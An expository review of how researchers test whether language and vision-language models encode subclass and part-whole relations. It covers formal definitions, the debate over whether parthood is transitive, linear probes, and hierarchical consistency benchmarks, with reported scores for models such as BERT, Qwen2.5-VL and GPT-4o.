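# Testing whether neural representations respect part-whole and subclass structure

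## The relations, and what it means for a model to respect them

An owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. A feather is part of a wing, and a wing is part of a bird. People use such facts to draw conclusions about things they have never encountered. For example, anyone who hears that a saw-whet is a kind of owl will expect it to have wings. Neural networks that process language or images start without any such rules. A training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network predicts the next word well, or matches pictures to captions, and whatever the network encodes about owls and birds is a by-product. Researchers have developed several ways to test whether what a trained network encodes conforms to the relations between classes, and between things and their parts. Understanding these tests requires a precise account of the relations themselves.

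### Subclass: owl, bird, animal

One class is a subclass of another when every member of the first is also a member of the second. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, write this as an implication. A class P is the parent of a class C if, for every thing v,

C(v) ⇒ P(v).

Pick anything at all; if it is an owl, it is a bird. People also call this the is-a relation.

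It follows from the definition that the subclass relation is transitive, so if owl implies bird and bird implies animal, then owl implies animal. The relation is also antisymmetric, meaning that two different classes cannot each be a subclass of the other, since they would then have the same members and count as one class. Properties pass down the hierarchy, so if all birds have feathers, all owls have feathers. *The Sequence Ontology*, which describes a vocabulary for annotating genomes, notes that conclusions about what a thing is run the other way, from the leaves of the hierarchy towards the root. For example, if something is an owl, we can conclude that it is a bird, but not the reverse.

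However, implication alone lets in too much. *Relations in biomedical ontologies* (Smith, Ceusters and colleagues, 2005), which gives strict definitions for the relations used in biological vocabularies, describes two problems. Every adult was once a child, so a definition that ignores time makes "adult" a subclass of "child". Accidental groupings also pass. Every bacterium in a particular Petri dish is a bacterium, but "bacterium in this Petri dish" doesn't belong in a classification of living things. The paper's definition therefore requires that anything belonging to C at a time t also belongs to P at t, and it admits only classes that the science recognises. Accidental groupings cause a similar problem in machine learning. If every owl in a set of photographs happens to sit on a branch, then "owl implies branch" holds throughout the data, even though owls are not always on branches.

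Penguins cannot fly, but the subclass relation still holds because every penguin is a bird. People accept "birds fly" as a generalisation with exceptions. Generalisations about anatomy have exceptions too, and *Representing default knowledge in biomedical ontologies* treats them as default rules, under which a human has an appendix by default, though a particular man named John may lack one. A test that assumes penguins inherit "can fly" from birds would penalise a model for correctly denying that penguins fly. Having feathers would be a safer property to test.

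### Part-of: feather, wing, bird

The part-of relation, which linguists call meronymy, holds primarily between individual things, such as this feather and this wing. Smith and colleagues define it for classes using what they call an "all-some" form. Class C is part of class D if every instance of C is, at every time it exists, part of some instance of D. For example, cell nucleus is part of cell. The definition doesn't require every instance of D to have an instance of C as a part. They point out that menopause is part of aging, although aging can happen without menopause. Likewise, "every wing is part of a bird" could be true without "every bird has a wing" being true, and vice versa.

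The running example, "a feather is part of a wing", fails by this standard. Bat wings have no feathers, many feathers grow on tails, and a feather lying on the forest floor isn't part of anything. People mean something looser and more generic by the sentence, and tests of language models nearly always rely on that loose reading. *Spatial location and its relevance for terminological inferences in bio-ontologies* points out that "part-of" between classes seems intuitive at first but is ambiguous, whereas the classical theory concerns individuals.

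That classical theory is mereology, the formal study of parts and wholes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003), the usual starting point is that part-of is a partial order:

- everything is part of itself (reflexivity);
- any part of a part of a thing is part of that thing (transitivity);
- no two distinct things are part of each other (antisymmetry).

Calling a bird part of itself is odd English, so there is also a relation of proper parthood, which LibreTexts' *Part-Whole Relations* defines by adding a condition: x is part of y, and y is not part of x. Nothing is a proper part of itself, and if the wing is a proper part of the bird, the bird is not part of the wing. Strictly this last property is asymmetry, although Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, call it antisymmetry and make it the basis of their experiments on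 language models. They chose it because hardly anyone disputes it. (A few philosophers do. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a statue and the clay it consists of are parts of each other. The view has not caught on.)

Part-of and subclass also combine, and the combinations have a pattern. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, give this case:

> Wings are parts of birds.
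> Birds are creatures.
> So wings are parts of creatures.

The inference is valid, but it would not be if the conclusion were "wings are creatures." A system that stored part-whole and subclass relations as the same kind of link between "smaller" and "larger" concepts could not distinguish the valid conclusion from the invalid one.

English does not always distinguish part-whole relations from subclass and other relations. A wheel is clearly not a kind of car, but Winston and colleagues note that frying can be described as either part of cooking or a type of it. Proietti and Lenci add that "the dog is part of the mammals" uses part-whole wording to express class membership, and that "Mary has a son" has the same form as "the car has a wheel". These ambiguities affect any test that uses English sentences to probe a model.

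### Why the transitivity of part-of is disputed

A feather is part of a wing, a wing is part of a bird, and a feather is part of a bird. In an example from Proietti and Lenci, however, a branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest, yet it sounds wrong to say that a branch is part of a forest.

Winston and colleagues attribute such failures to equivocation. They distinguish six relations that "part of" can express, which differ in three features. A part is functional if its role in the whole restricts where it can be, like the handle of a cup. It is homeomerous if it is the same kind of thing as the whole, as a slice of pie is still pie. It is separable if it can in principle be detached from the whole.

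| Type of part-of | Example | Functional | Homeomerous | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component and integral object | handle, cup | yes | no | yes |
| Member and collection | tree, forest | no | no | yes |
| Portion and mass | slice, pie | no | yes | yes |
| Stuff and object | steel, bike | no | no | no |
| Feature and activity | paying, shopping | yes | no | no |
| Place and area | oasis, desert | no | yes | no |

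They argue that each type is transitive on its own, but that transitivity can fail when an argument mixes two types. A feather is a component of a wing and a wing is a component of a bird, so the feather is a component of the bird. A branch is a component of a tree, but the tree is a member of a forest, so it doesn't follow that the branch is part of the forest. The paper gives an invalid argument for each of the fifteen possible pairings. One of them concerns Simpson, a member of a philosophy department, whose finger is a part of Simpson but not of the department.

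The linguist D. A. Cruse offered a different explanation in 1979, which Winston and colleagues discuss. A door has a handle and a house has a door, yet "the house has a handle" is bizarre. Fingers are part of the hand and the hand is part of the arm, yet "the fingers are part of the arm" suggests a deformity. Cruse proposed that some parts are attachments, and that transitivity fails wherever the chain crosses one. One can say that the fingers are attached to the hand, but not that the palm is. Since the hand is attached to the arm, the fingers do not count as part of the arm. Winston and colleagues reply that fingers are included in the arm, and that the sentence is odd only because the listener hears "attached to" in place of "part of". Their reply seems right, at least for this case. A wing is attached to a bird's body much as a hand is attached to an arm, so Cruse's rule would seem to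 imply that wing feathers are not part of the bird, although people readily accept that they are.

The six-way scheme has its own difficulties. Vieu and Aurnague (2007), in *Part-of relations, functionality and dependence*, call the thesis "too simple" because membership is not transitive even when no other part-whole relation is involved. Texas is part of the USA, and the USA is part of the UN, but Texas is not part of the UN. Johansson, in *On the Transitivity of the Parthood Relations*, gives a similar example in which "direct organizational part" keeps one meaning throughout. A platoon is a direct organizational part of a company, and the company is one of a battalion, but the platoon is not a direct organizational part of the battalion. Johansson also gives an arithmetical example. If x fills 60% of y, and y fills 60% of z, then x fills 36% of z, not 60%.

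Varzi (2006), in *A Note on the Transitivity of Parthood*, accepts all the examples but still defends the classical view. Functional part, direct part and 60% part are narrower relations than part, and a narrower relation need not inherit transitivity from a broader one. The door handle has no function in the house as a whole, but it adds to the house's mass, occupies some of its space and perishes if the house does, so it is part of the house in the broad sense. Johansson disputes Varzi's reasoning but agrees that the plain two-place relation is transitive.

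Varzi's answer is economical and probably correct as metaphysics. It is less useful for testing a language model, because the model learned from speakers who mostly use "part" in its narrow senses. A model that declines to call a branch part of a forest is following good usage, so counting this as missing structure would be a mistake. Defensible test items include chains that use a single type of part-whole relation and on which speakers agree (such as feather, wing, bird or carburettor, engine, car). Reversals such as "the bird is part of the wing" are also defensible, because they are wrong on every account that has supporters.

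### What goes with what

Classes and parts also constrain what can appear together. Some combinations are required, since every owl is a bird and an intact owl has wings. Others are possible but not required, such as an owl and a barn. Others are impossible, since no animal is both an owl and a penguin. Ontologists record this kind of impossibility explicitly by declaring two classes disjoint.

These constraints differ from co-occurrence, which is how often two words, objects or features appear together in a dataset. A high count doesn't establish any particular relation, since the words "owl" and "penguin" may appear together in articles about zoos although nothing is both. Nor does a count of zero show that a combination is impossible, since a dataset may have no photograph of an owl with a submarine even though one could be taken.

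A deeper limitation is that co-occurrence is symmetric, while the subclass and part-of relations each hold in one direction only. "Owl" appears with "bird" exactly as often as "bird" appears with "owl". Dividing by how common each word is recovers some direction, but it doesn't show which relation holds, or whether either does. Suppose "bird" occurs in 100 captions, and "owl" occurs in 10 of those and no others. The probability of "bird" given "owl" is then 1, and the probability of "owl" given "bird" is 0.1. The probabilities would be the same for "feather" or "birdbath" if each also occurred in 10 captions, always with "bird". But a feather is part of a bird rather than a kind of bird, and a birdbath is neither.

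Such counts therefore cannot determine the relations by themselves. Language models have more information because they process words in order, and "an owl is a bird" and "a bird is an owl" are different sequences. One has to test whether a given model has used this difference.

### Inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. This embedding is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and it is the same wherever the token appears. A vector that a model uses to represent a whole image or a class is also called an embedding.

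The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the previous ones. An activation is the vector that a model computes at some layer while processing a particular input. Activations depend on context. The word "owl" starts from the same embedding in "the owl" and "a night owl", but the later layers can produce quite different activations for the bird and for the person who stays up late.

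The last layer of the model is the unembedding, a matrix with one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. The model gives each token a probability proportional to exp(u · h), where h is the final activation, so a token whose vector points the same way as h becomes likely.

Image-text encoders such as CLIP map pictures and captions into a shared space. Training pushes the vector for a photograph of an owl towards the vector for "a photo of an owl". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

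Research in this area often uses linear probes and interventions. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To look for "bird", a researcher collects an activation h for each of many words, labels each word as bird or not, and fits a direction w and a threshold b such that w · h + b is positive for the birds. If the probe also works on words outside its training data, the activations contain information about which things are birds. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation, for example by adding a vector that should turn "bird" into "fish", lets the remaining layers run, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Unlike a probe, an intervention can show that the model relies on the information.

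### Where the right answers come from

Scoring a model requires a list of true relations, and two databases supply many of them. WordNet, which psychologists and linguists at Princeton began developing in 1985, groups English words into sets of synonyms and connects the sets by is-a, part-of and other links. ConceptNet is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as subject, relation and object, such as "wheel, part of, car". Much of it comes from volunteers and other reference works.

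People built WordNet and ConceptNet for their own purposes, and some of the links are debatable. For instance, WordNet places gold under noble metal, although gold is arguably an instance of noble metal rather than a subclass. WordNet also gives some classes more than one parent, so a researcher who wants a tree has to remove links. Schwalbe and colleagues describe ConceptNet as large but "less principled" than the formal ontologies they use.

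Databases curated by specialists can have this problem too. Smith and colleagues report that versions of the Gene Ontology from before 2004 allowed at least three readings of "part of", so three of the four rules in its documentation for reasoning with the hierarchy were logically incorrect. When a model disagrees with a database, the model may be wrong, the link may be wrong, or the link may express a different relation from the one the test assumed.

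### Four things "respect" can mean

The claim that a model respects the fact that an owl is a bird could be about the model's outputs, what a probe can decode, the geometry of its vectors, or what the model uses when it computes an answer. People easily confuse these, but in practice tests of them can disagree. Proietti and Lenci tested the part-of relation with prompts, sentence probabilities and vector geometry, and got mixed results.

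**The outputs obey the relation.** The model answers "yes" to "Is an owl a bird?" and "no" to "Are all birds owls?", or labels a photograph correctly at each level of a taxonomy. A model could do this by memorising each answer separately. Its activations for "the owl slept" and "the robin slept" might then share nothing that marks both as birds. In that case, a probe trained on robins and sparrows would have no bird signal to detect in the owl's activations, the vectors would not form a tree, and there would be no shared "bird" representation for an intervention to change.

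**The relation can be decoded.** Here a probe can pick out the birds. In a space of 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 40 vectors in general position under any labelling, even a random one, so success on the training words is not evidence that the model encodes the relation. Success on new words is evidence that the information is there, but the model may not use it. An image model could carry enough detail about beaks and feathers for a probe to find birds, yet base its own output on whether the background is sky. It would then classify a gull in flight as a bird and miss an owl in a barn. Schwalbe and colleagues also note that embeddings can tell classes apart accurately and still have a geometry that violates human expectations about which classes belong together. When they clustered the image embeddings of ten everyday classes from SigLIP, an encoder of the same family as CLIP,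 "bird" ended up in a group with "deer".

**The geometry mirrors the relation.** For example, the vectors for owl, robin and penguin cluster around the vector for bird, with other animals further away. These distances don't show which class contains which, because the distance from owl to bird equals the distance from bird to owl. A model with well-arranged embeddings might still classify "every bird is an owl" as true. The arrangement might also exist only in the embedding table and be absent from the activations of the later layers, where the model computes its answer.

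**The model uses the relation.** To answer whether an owl has feathers, it retrieves the parent class and takes the property from there. If an intervention replaces "bird" with "fish" and the answer switches from feathers to scales, that is good evidence of use. The parent class can still be wrong. A model that files penguins under fish and consistently answers that they have scales and gills is reasoning by inheritance, but its outputs are false. A linear probe for "bird" would miss the penguin, and it might also miss the owl if the model's encoding of the class is not linearly separable. The distances between class vectors need not resemble any taxonomy, as long as later layers can retrieve the parent class.

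## Whether a model's answers agree across levels of a taxonomy

The most direct way to test a model is to ask it about one thing at several levels of a taxonomy and check that the answers are consistent. If a model labels a photograph "barn owl" but chooses "fish" over "bird" for the same photograph, its answers contradict each other, however well its vectors mirror the taxonomy. Researchers first ran such tests on short lists of nouns, and later on photographs, with taxonomic paths from phylum to species.

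### Early tests on BERT

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in blanks in sentences, and researchers tested its knowledge in the same way. One early test had 18 sentences of the form "A robin is a ___". BERT got all 18 right when choosing among nine classes (bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable). Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues put the sentences into the plural, as in "Robins are ___", in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (2020). Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can complete both versions, but BERT got only 14 of the plural ones right. On a longer list of 576 nouns, it was right for 68% in the singular, 44% in the plural and 37% in both. Its errors in the plural included completing "Cars are ___" with "trees".

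The plural may just be an unusual sentence to complete, but word2vec, an older and cruder method, still did better. It gives each word a single fixed vector, and choosing the nearest of the nine class words gave the right class in both forms for 44% of the nouns. BERT did best, at 78%, on pairs that appear on Wikipedia in the exact form "X is a Y", and Ravichander and colleagues suspect that it was recalling sentences it had seen. That is plausible, but BERT also did better on common nouns in general, which are more likely to appear in such sentences.

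They also trained a classifier on BERT's vectors to decide whether one word names a parent class of another. It was right for 93% of new pairs when the parent class had appeared in training, but only 58% when the parent class was new. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise birds and vehicles but learned very little about the subclass relation in general.

Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues (2023) compared vectors directly in *Probing Pretrained Language Models with Hierarchy Properties*. They gave each model a word from a small WordNet tree with its definition, and checked whether the word's vector was closer to its parent's vector than to a sibling's (another child of the same parent). This held for 38% of the test items in BERT, fewer than chance would give, and for 70% in a 2021 model trained to match sentences of similar meaning. The test is stricter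 than the subclass relation warrants, because owls can be a subclass of birds without resembling birds in general more than they resemble hawks.

Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know That the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, used WordNet to examine whether BERT treats the relation as transitive. A model that accepts that A is a B and that B is a C, but rejects that A is a C, is inconsistent, and one can detect this without checking its answers against a database. Yuan He and colleagues (2023) used formal ontologies to build OntoLAMA, a benchmark of subsumption (whether one class falls under another).

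BERT's scores are weak evidence about later models, which answer questions directly instead of completing sentences. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o the names of bird species and asked for the order, family and genus of each. It got all three right 98.8% of the time. Naming a bird's broader classes from a photograph is harder.

### Scoring a whole path

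Most tests on pictures report hierarchical consistent accuracy, or HCA. Let f(xᵢ, j) be the model's answer for image i at level j of the taxonomy, and let yᵢⱼ be the right answer. With N images, and Lᵢ levels for image i,

HCA = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1[f(xᵢ, j) = yᵢⱼ], where j runs from 1 to Lᵢ.

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the product is 1 only if every answer for that image is right. Leaf accuracy counts only the most specific level, such as the species:

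leaf accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ, Lᵢ) = y for the leaf of image i].

HCA can never exceed leaf accuracy, because an image counts toward HCA only if the model gets every level right, including the leaf. The difference between the two scores is the share of images for which the model gets the leaf right and at least one broader class wrong. If the taxonomy is sound, the model's answers for each of these images contradict each other. A wide gap can have more mundane causes than a serious misunderstanding of the taxonomy.

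If a model is right 95% of the time at each of a taxonomy's five levels, and its errors at one level are independent of its errors at the others, it gets all five levels right for 0.95⁵ of the images, or about 77%. This 18-point gap arises because the model's answers at different levels aren't connected, and it can arise even if the model has correctly learned which class contains which. A model that identified the species correctly for 95% of the images and correctly derived the broader classes from it would get all five levels right for 95% of them.

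Guessing also produces a gap between a model's accuracy at the leaf and how often it is right at every level. In a four-choice test with a six-level taxonomy, a model that guesses at random gets the leaf right 25% of the time and all six levels right with probability (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096. Its gap is about 25 points, even though it has no information about the pictures that could be inconsistent. A gap of that size is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency if a model's leaf accuracy is close to 25%.

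A better check is to compare how often the broader classes are all right when the leaf is right with how often they are all right when the leaf is wrong. If the two rates are equal, the model is in effect answering each level separately. (A difference doesn't prove that it connects them, since a blurred photograph can spoil every answer at once.)

### A million questions about pictures

Tan and colleagues built about a million four-choice questions from four collections of labelled pictures, which they arranged in six taxonomies:

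- iNaturalist 2021 supplied 5,388 animal species and 4,271 plant species, each with six levels.
- CUB-200 supplied 200 bird species with four levels.
- ImageNet, whose classes come from WordNet, supplied 397 kinds of animal with up to 11 levels and 491 kinds of artefact with up to seven.
- Food-101 supplied 84 dishes with up to four levels.

For each picture, the model answered a separate question at each level of the taxonomy, such as which order a plant belongs to. All four options came from that level. To make the questions hard, the researchers used SigLIP to find the three wrong labels at that level that were closest to the picture, and used them as the wrong options.

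The table gives HCA and then leaf accuracy, in per cent, for some of the models. The first three are image-text encoders, which choose the option whose vector is closest to the picture's. The others are multimodal language models.

| Model (year of release) | iNaturalist animals | iNaturalist plants | CUB birds | ImageNet animals | ImageNet artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP (2022) | 1.0 / 23.5 | 0.2 / 28.1 | 4.3 / 80.4 | 12.6 / 81.1 | 9.1 / 83.6 |
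| SigLIP (2023) | 2.2 / 12.7 | 0.5 / 18.8 | 23.2 / 73.8 | 24.4 / 86.9 | 6.4 / 87.2 |
| BioCLIP 2 (2025) | 41.8 / 95.9 | 37.9 / 95.3 | 55.8 / 92.9 | 8.3 / 72.6 | 1.4 / 55.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (2024) | 4.5 / 26.5 | 4.5 / 27.5 | 11.5 / 44.2 | 34.4 / 65.5 | 17.2 / 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 19.4 / 41.3 | 17.7 / 41.6 | 43.8 / 65.5 | 56.0 / 80.0 | 16.5 / 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 35.7 / 54.2 | 32.8 / 55.0 | 66.4 / 75.0 | 64.1 / 80.5 | 21.1 / 85.6 |
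| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 32.4 / 51.7 | 19.2 / 42.6 | 57.3 / 67.6 | 59.6 / 77.9 | 25.1 / 84.0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 43.0 / 63.8 | 35.5 / 63.0 | 82.0 / 87.3 | 67.7 / 85.5 | 27.6 / 86.1 |

Every model has a gap between its leaf accuracy and its whole-path accuracy on every taxonomy, but the gaps have different causes. LLaVA-OneVision's leaf accuracy on iNaturalist is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its gap there is mostly noise. OpenCLIP picked the right bird species 80% of the time but got the whole path right for only 4% of pictures. Its average score across the four levels implies that it was right about 36% of the time on order, family and genus, not far above guessing. Web captions seldom mention Procellariiformes, the order that contains the albatrosses, so OpenCLIP probably has no useful vector for the name. But unfamiliar names can't be the only cause, because BioCLIP 2,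 which learned from pictures of organisms with their full taxonomic names, identified 95% of plant species and still got only 38% of the paths right.

SigLIP's leaf scores on iNaturalist are below 25%, but they are less poor than they look because the wrong options are the labels to which SigLIP gives the highest similarity scores for the picture. SigLIP can therefore be right only when it would have picked the correct species out of thousands.

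The main question about the multimodal language models is whether they connect their answers at all. Tan and colleagues also scored Qwen2.5-VL-7B on shorter paths, and it got all five levels above the species right for 35% of the plant pictures. Identifying the species made surprisingly little difference to these answers. Combining the 35% figure with the scores in the table shows that the model got all five levels right for 42% of the pictures whose species it identified correctly and 30% of those whose species it got wrong.

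Some of the correct species answers were lucky guesses, which weakens the comparison. If the model guessed evenly among the four options whenever it didn't recognise a plant, it recognised about 22% of the plants and got the rest of the path right for a little over half of those. This rough estimate suggests that guessing accounts for only part of the gap.

The difficulty of the wrong options does not explain the model's inconsistency either. When Tan and colleagues drew the wrong options at random, the same model's leaf accuracy on plants rose to 94% and its HCA to 70%. Its average accuracy over the six levels was 93%, and independent errors at that rate would give an HCA of about 64%. The model's answers were therefore only slightly more consistent than they would be if its errors at each level were independent.

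Changes to the prompt helped little. Asking the models to reason step by step had no clear effect, and putting the whole bird taxonomy into the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's HCA on birds from 44% to 33%. Larger models did better, with the gap on birds falling from 22 points for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters to 12 points with 32 billion and 9 points with 72 billion. Newer models were not always better, since Qwen3-VL-32B scored 19% on plants and its predecessor of the same size scored 25%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are not reliable estimates for the models of late 2026.

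### The same questions without pictures

Tan and colleagues then replaced each picture with the name of its leaf class, so the model no longer had to recognise anything. This gave about 0.7 million text questions. For the open models, they put the questions to the language model inside each multimodal model. The table shows the resulting HCA in per cent.

| Model | iNaturalist animals | CUB birds | ImageNet animals | ImageNet artefacts |
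|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 11.6 | 33.5 | 56.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.1 | 63.9 | 68.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 67.9 | 90.6 | 82.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.1 | 93.0 | 84.5 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.9 | 98.8 | 89.6 | 42.3 |

They conclude that the language model is the bottleneck in open models because it lacks the taxonomic knowledge that consistent answers require. As evidence, they note that open models do best with pictures on the taxonomies where they also do best with text. They found correlations between 0.86 and 0.95 after dividing the picture HCA by leaf accuracy. Training on images did not cause the weakness, since the original language models mostly did no better.

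Missing taxonomic knowledge must be part of the explanation for the smaller models, since a model that cannot name a plant's family when told its species will not reliably name it from a photograph. But the correlations cover only a handful of taxonomies, and the artefacts, which lower both scores, have their own problems. The larger models also fit the explanation poorly. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got the whole path right for 88% of plants when given the species name, but when given pictures, it did so for only 60% of the plants whose species it got right. GPT-4o has the same problem, and Tan and colleagues exempt it from their conclusion.

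An experiment in the paper's appendix counts more directly against the bottleneck claim. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on text questions about plant taxonomy, which raised its HCA on plants from 64% to 88% in text but only from 18% to 22% in pictures. They take the small gain on pictures as support for their view. However, if missing knowledge had been the main obstacle, the text training should have raised the picture score far more.

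It seems more likely that the model doesn't use information it has learned. To answer a question about a plant's family, it could first identify the species and then recall the family, but it may be matching the picture directly to the family names. It also doesn't always use information in the prompt. Adding the complete bird taxonomy to the text prompt, with every species' ancestors listed, raised its HCA only from 66% to 75%, even though it could have copied every answer from the list.

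### What linear probes recover

Tan and colleagues' paper mainly compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers with what linear probes can read from its activations. They trained a separate probe for each level of the taxonomy, on the average of the vectors that represent the picture, at three points: where the vectors leave the image encoder, after the component that converts them into the language model's format, and at the language model's last layer. For both birds and plants, the probes scored higher than the model's answers on leaf accuracy and much higher on HCA. The probes did about equally well at all three points.

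The probes also had the harder task. They chose among all 4,271 plant species and identified about 65% of them, whereas the model chose among four options and identified 42%. The visual information needed for a consistent path through the taxonomy is therefore still present in the last layer.

The probe results don't show whether the model has learned the taxonomy. The plant probes were trained on 42,710 labelled pictures to match vectors to families, which a probe can do if plants of the same family look alike. The model didn't get this training, so it had to rely on its general training to connect a plant's appearance with a Latin name. The researchers also report the best test score each probe reached during training, which slightly overstates the probes' accuracy.

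The contrast is sharper when the model gets only a plant's name instead of a picture. Probes on the deeper layers' activations recovered the path almost perfectly, while the model's own answers reached 64%. The probes were trained on 2,508 species and tested on 1,763 new ones, so they could not have memorised the test species.

However, the species names make this easier than it sounds. They are Latin names such as *Panthera leo*, in which the first word is the genus, and the training and test sets contained different species but shared the higher classes. A probe that detects the word *Panthera*, and has learned which family and order go with it, can give the right path for a species that was not in its training set. Holding out whole genera or families would be a better test of whether the activations encode the taxonomy. The model's failure is still striking, since the name gave it the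 genus too.

Tan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B also has nearly orthogonal directions for parent and child classes, but this geometry does not guarantee consistent answers.

### When the taxonomy is at fault

In the text test, GPT-4o scored 97% on iNaturalist's animals, 90% on ImageNet's animals and 42% on ImageNet's artefacts. The two ImageNet scores are the closer comparison because both hierarchies come from WordNet. Either GPT-4o has learned much less about tools and furniture than about animals, which would be odd, or many of the artefact questions have no single right answer.

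The other models' scores suggest that the problem lies in the questions. HCA rises steadily from the weakest model to the strongest on the other taxonomies, but on artefacts it levels off at about 42%, with two sizes of Qwen and GPT-4o within about a point of one another. Models would share a ceiling like this if a fixed portion of the answer key were wrong or arbitrary. That portion need not be large, because HCA requires every answer on the path to match. If a path has five levels and a perfectly informed model disagrees with the key on 16% of the questions, its HCA will be about 42%.

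WordNet's hierarchy makes some questions ambiguous. It lists "instrument" and "musical instrument" side by side under "device", although every musical instrument is an instrument, so someone shown a violin could defend either answer. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o and Wikipedia to find and repair such cases, but they still describe the intermediate classes as abstract and vague. Their ImageNet questions also don't name a level, because WordNet's levels have no names. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) leaves out the ImageNet taxonomies for these reasons. It cites a question that shows a desktop computer and offers "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment", with only "machine" marked correct.

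The method of choosing wrong options makes this worse because it selects the labels at the same level that best match the picture, and in a loose taxonomy these are often also true of it. Biological ranks largely avoid the problem because a plant belongs to exactly one family. Photographs of artefacts also often show several objects, so a question about a broad class may seem to concern any of them. The artefact scores are therefore weak evidence of how well any model handles the subclass relation, and the results for plants, birds and animals deserve more weight.

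### Other ways of scoring

HCA gives no credit for being nearly right. If the picture shows a barn owl and the model's answer is "bird", the answer is true but unspecific, and scoring it like "truck" throws information away. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, use two measures that give partial credit. Let anc(v) be the set containing a class v and all its ancestors, p the predicted class and t the true one. For a single picture,

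hierarchical precision = |anc(p) ∩ anc(t)| / |anc(p)|,

hierarchical recall = |anc(p) ∩ anc(t)| / |anc(t)|.

An image's correct label is "barn owl", and the path to it in the taxonomy is animal, bird, owl, barn owl. The answer "bird" has a precision of 2/2, because everything it implies is true, and a recall of 2/4, because it leaves out half of the path. The answer "penguin" also has a recall of 2/4, but its precision is 2/3 because "penguin" itself is wrong.

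These measures changed the ranking of eight models from 2023 and 2024. LLaVA came last on iNaturalist when only exact matches counted, but it had high precision because its answers were vague and rarely false. GPT-4 gave more specific answers and more false ones. The scores depend on matching free text to a class in the taxonomy. The best automatic method found the exact class for only 47% of 416 answers that the researchers had matched by hand. Many of the misses were close, but small differences between models may be unreliable.

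Hierarchical precision, hierarchical recall and mistake severity each apply to one answer at a time, so they don't show whether several answers agree. Mistake severity usually means the height in the taxonomy of the lowest common ancestor of the wrong answer and the right one. By this measure, confusing a barn owl with a shark is a more severe mistake than confusing it with a tawny owl.

*Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Li, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2025) reports two scores for whole paths. Full-path accuracy is the same measure as HCA. The tree-based inconsistency error rate is the share of predicted paths that do not exist in the taxonomy, whether or not the answers are right. The table shows the measures for three sets of answers about a picture of a barn owl.

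| Answers, from broad to specific | Full path right | Path exists | Precision and recall of last answer | Mistake severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird, owl, tawny owl | no | yes | 3/4, 3/4 | 1 |
| fish, shark, great white shark | no | yes | 1/4, 1/4 | 3 |
| bird, penguin, barn owl | no | no | 1, 1 | 0 |

Only the third set contradicts itself, yet it scores perfectly on the measures that use only the last answer. Full-path accuracy is the same for all three sets. The inconsistency rate separates the contradiction from ordinary mistakes, so it is the most direct measure of whether a model respects the subclass relation. However, a model that called everything a great white shark, a shark and a fish would have an inconsistency rate of zero.

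The inconsistency rate does not suit the four-choice format. Tan and colleagues chose the wrong answer options separately at each level, so if a model mistakes a barn owl for another bird, that bird's family may not be among the options, and the model then cannot be consistently wrong. Li, Gangireddy and colleagues let their models choose among all the classes at each level. For 98% of the bird pictures, CLIP without further training gave a path that does not exist in the taxonomy.

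### Training for consistency

Fine-tuning on ordinary taxonomy questions helps somewhat. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about plant pictures, and its HCA on plants rose from 18% to 29%. Its HCA on the animal and bird taxonomies, which it wasn't trained on, rose by 2 to 4 points.

Li, Gangireddy and colleagues added two terms to the training objective of CLIP, a model from 2021. One rewards the model for matching the whole path from the broadest class to the leaf. The other gives a little of the credit for the right class to its siblings, so that confusing two related birds is penalized less than confusing unrelated ones. On birds, using both terms instead of standard fine-tuning raised full-path accuracy from 50% to 73% and lowered the inconsistency rate from 22% to 6%. The improvements were similar on aircraft and smaller on butterflies. On chest X-rays the reported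 inconsistency rate rose from 12% to 19%, but this may be a misprint, because the paper's tables give conflicting figures for another setting on the same data.

Another approach uses a specialist model, BioCLIP 2. In *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, He, Tan and Peng (2026) trained two small Qwen models from 2025 so that their internal vectors for pictures and answers resembled BioCLIP 2's, alternating this with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. HCA on plants rose from 6% to 13% for the smaller model and from 11% to 20% for the larger, which is still low. Reinforcement learning alone accounted for much of the gain. BioCLIP 2 itself reached only 38% on plants in Tan and colleagues' test, so it may not be an ideal model to learn consistency from.

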